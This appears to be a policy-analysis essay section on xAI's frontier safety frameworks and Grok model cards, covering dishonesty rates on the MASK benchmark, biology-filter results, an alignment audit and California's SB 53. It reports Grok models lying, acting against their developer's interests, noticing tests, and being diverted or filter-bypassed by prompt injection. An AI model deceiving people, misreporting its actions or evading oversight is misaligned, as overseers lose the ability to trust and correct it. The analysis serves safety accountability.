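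The first version of Grok 4's model card named the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) as an outside evaluator. On 21 or 22 August, xAI removed the name and a paragraph on the institute's findings without announcing the change, and the card is still dated 20 August. AI Lab Watch preserves the deleted paragraph, according to which the institute had largely confirmed xAI's own findings that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models, and that it fell short of human professionals at cyberattacks.

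xAI kept the reassuring finding that "third-party testing" puts Grok 4 below a human professional at cyberattacks, but it no longer names the tester. It removed the outside finding on weapons, although its own warning about biology remains. Stein-Perlman found the edit "somewhat suspicious" and didn't claim to know the reason, which may be innocent, such as a disagreement over whether xAI could name the institute. The edit removed the card's only named outside check on Grok 4's dangerous capabilities, and xAI did not reply to the critique.

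## Whether xAI kept to its framework, and how it was rated

About a week after publishing the August framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%, above the framework's 50% limit for deployment.

xAI published the figure without mentioning the limit, but it did explain why the result didn't worry it. Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable than Grok 4 on every dangerous skill xAI measured. It solved 22.5% of the Cybench hacking challenges, for example, against Grok 4's 43%. xAI also expected few people to use a coding tool as a general assistant. It suspected that its own safety training had pushed the rate up, by teaching the model to answer anything that didn't openly state a forbidden purpose.

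The limit had no exception for weak or specialised models, though the argument from weak capabilities is partly right. A model that is poor at hacking can't do much damage even if it lies, and AI Lab Watch itself thought the danger from misaligned models was still very small in 2025. The framework did let the benefits of a release outweigh a bad benchmark result, and xAI could have invoked that clause but didn't.

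The argument from intended use is weaker. xAI concedes in the same model card that developers can use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general chat model, which is why xAI ran the honesty test. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater in agentic work, where a model carries out a chain of actions by itself. A person reading a chatbot's lie may doubt it, but a coding agent edits files and runs commands, so it can do something unwanted and then misreport it. Grok Code Fast 1 was also fairly easy to divert. Attackers succeeded 26.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a test in which they try to turn a model from its assigned task to a malicious one.

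xAI had a better defence, which it didn't use. It ran MASK without the coding tools, so the 71.9% reveals little about how the model behaves while writing software. But that would have left xAI with no relevant evidence on loss of control for this model, because MASK was the only test with a limit attached.

AI Lab Watch pointed out the breach, and The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The accusation is only partly fair, because anyone who compared the two documents could see the problem.

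### Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1

In September a second model, Grok 4 Fast, exceeded the limit. It is a cheaper, general-purpose version of Grok 4, so the coding defence doesn't apply to it. The model can either reason before it answers or reply at once, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without.

xAI also tried adding a line to the system prompt that told the model to be truthful. The rates fell to 21% and 54%, so the faster mode still failed. The card contradicts itself on whether users got this protection. In one passage xAI writes that it has implemented an honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed system prompt contains no such instruction. It advises developers who care about truthfulness to switch reasoning on and add the instruction themselves. The framework had no rule for a model with two modes,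 so xAI might argue that the passing mode was the one that counted. But it released both.

Grok 4.1 followed in November, and the watchdog's account of it contains a mistake. Gallagher writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking, the version that reasons first, had an "honesty rate of 49%", just below the threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 49% as the *dishonesty* rate. xAI counts every answer that isn't a lie as honest, so an honesty rate of 49% would mean a dishonesty rate of 51%, which would breach the limit. The actual dishonesty rate was within the limit, as was the 46% for the version that answers at once.

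Grok 4.1 passed narrowly. xAI used 1,000 questions, and if they are a fair sample of such situations, chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points either way. Grok 4.1 was also more dishonest than Grok 4, whose rate was 43%, although xAI reports in the card that training the new model to be honest reduced its lying.

The card also has the best public evidence on xAI's other limit, which requires Grok to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter that screens users' messages missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When testers used prompt injection, which means adding text designed to mislead the system, the filter missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. These figures cover only the filter, and the model may still refuse a question that gets through. Grok 4.1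 therefore probably met the limit for plain questions, but it may not have met it under prompt injection, if the limit applies to such attacks.

xAI also admitted an error that affects its earlier claims. Its set of harmful requests covers six languages, but for previous model cards it had tested only the English ones. The reassuring figure for Grok 4, which answered at most 1% of those requests, was therefore a result for English. Tested in all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without.

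### The December 2025 framework

On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) published a new version of its framework, titled Frontier AI Framework, and declared that it complied with the law. The new version kept the same two numerical limits and the clause that allows the benefits of a release to outweigh a bad benchmark result. It described its thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize".

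The main addition is the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Unlike the February draft's definition, this one covers loss of control. But xAI still doesn't connect its limits to the chance of such an incident.

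xAI also added a sentence on its own use of its models, promising to review risks such as "oversight evasion" before a wide internal rollout. Stein-Perlman had criticised the August framework for not mentioning internal deployment.

In a data disclosure at the end of the document, xAI writes that it began training Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast in about September 2024. The February draft covered only models not yet in development, so it never applied to any of the three.

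### The June 2026 framework

The version of 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) is a different kind of document, which takes much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risks", and a company can sign the code to show that it meets those duties. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

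xAI now assesses four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a persuasive model to cause large-scale harm. It promises a full assessment at least once a year, with smaller ones after events such as a serious incident or the release of an updated model. Its security goal now covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, whom the earlier versions left out. It is also franker about hacking. In December xAI had relied on outside tests that put its models below a human professional. In June it writes that frontier models equipped with the right tools can already give attackers meaningful help.

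Under its clearest rule on releases so far, xAI will develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Its earlier limits applied only to deployment. The new rule is much closer to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the threshold. The passage on accepting risk also no longer lets expected benefits excuse a bad result.

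Outsiders can no longer check whether xAI follows the rule, because the June framework contains no numerical limit and names no benchmarks. xAI refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins but doesn't describe them, and it doesn't explain why it dropped the two limits. Paragraph II asks for testable thresholds. xAI may well have detailed thresholds that it keeps private or shares with the AI Office, but the public can't use them.

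Outsiders caught the Grok Code Fast 1 breach because they could compare two published numbers. If the June framework had applied, xAI could have judged the model's risks acceptable for the reasons it gave in the model card, and nobody could have shown that it had broken a rule.

### How xAI now scores honesty

xAI kept testing for dishonesty, but it changed the test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, the rate fell to 27% on a "modified version" of MASK. xAI doesn't describe the modification, and it compares the result with Grok 4's old 43%, so it isn't clear how much of the fall is real. It reports no rate for the mode in which several copies of Grok work together, because the test interferes with their instructions. The December limit still applied at that point, so for this mode there was no result to hold against it.

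The same card includes an alignment audit, which critics had asked for. An automated tool puts the model into detailed scenarios and records how it behaves. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests in 4% of the relevant scenarios, down from 12% for Grok 4. But it was more willing to help with misuse when a system prompt encouraged it (32%, up from 16%). In 9% of all scenarios the model remarked that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledges that it may have noticed more often without mentioning it. The audit is far more informative about loss of control than a single honesty score, although xAI sets no limit on any of the results.

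With Grok 4.5, the company also dropped the honesty limit in practice. The model came out on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), issued under the company's trading name at the time, SpaceXAI, is dated 14 July. It reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and calls the honesty result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

That number comes from a regraded test, MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This partly addresses the critics' objection to cases like the zoo assistant's. But the new rates can't be compared with the old ones, so nobody can tell from the 0.67% figure whether Grok became more honest or whether most of its former lies now count as role-play.

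| Model | Date on model card | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
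| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

In the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI writes that the last model in the table scores below the "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge defined in the June framework, but the public text of that framework defines none. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the average for expert virologists, so any threshold for that test must be even higher. The company did open the revised card with a list of its corrections, including one to the honesty result, which is better practice than the unannounced edit to Grok 4's card a year earlier.

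### What SB 53 changes

The Seoul commitments set no penalty for breaking them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including for models they use internally, and lets the state fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Grok Code Fast 1 came out four months before the law took effect, so the law did not apply to that breach.

Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a dispute over OpenAI illustrates the problem. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Nathan Calvin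 of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

If a company can dispute a fairly specific rule in this way, a rule that depends on the word "acceptable" will be much harder to enforce. If an xAI model had exceeded 50% on MASK in early 2026, California would have had a simple case to examine, though xAI could have cited its clause on expected benefits. Under the June framework, the state would have to show that xAI skipped its assessment or didn't honestly believe the result. The law thus gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since these contain fewer commitments they could violate.

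Gallagher makes a similar point about Anthropic, which wrote a separate, thinner document for the law and kept its detailed policy voluntary. Gallagher also considers the $1 million maximum penalty trivial for companies of this size and notes that nobody independent checks whether they follow their frameworks. For the opposing view, Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who sees the law's lack of detailed requirements as a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to set the right standards. That is a good reason not to put a MASK limit into a statute, but a weaker one for a company to remove the limit from its own policy.

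### Two systematic ratings

Researchers have also graded xAI alongside its competitors. The two main ratings measure different things, and neither directly tests the Seoul pledge.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. For each of the 780 scores, the team recorded supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so others can check the scores.

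All twelve companies scored low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since they compare it with industries that have had decades of practice. But they calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so companies could avoid much of the shortfall. xAI's 2025 frameworks fit two findings about the industry as a whole. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped.

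The study assesses whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company could therefore release a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% without lowering its score, but its score might fall if it deleted the limit that the model exceeded.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index looks at companies more broadly, so their conduct can affect the grade. In December 2025 xAI received a D overall and a D+ for its safety framework. In July 2026 those grades fell to an F and a D. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh and was the only American company with a failing grade. Anthropic came first with a C+.

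The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and a survey that xAI did not answer, so some of xAI's fall may reflect the missing answers or progress at other companies rather than worse behaviour at xAI. The grade for the framework may also be based on the December version, because xAI published the June version only shortly before the index came out. Axios reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns, so a less concerned panel might have given every company higher grades. The panel's concerns would not explain why xAI fell three places, since the same panel graded its competitors.
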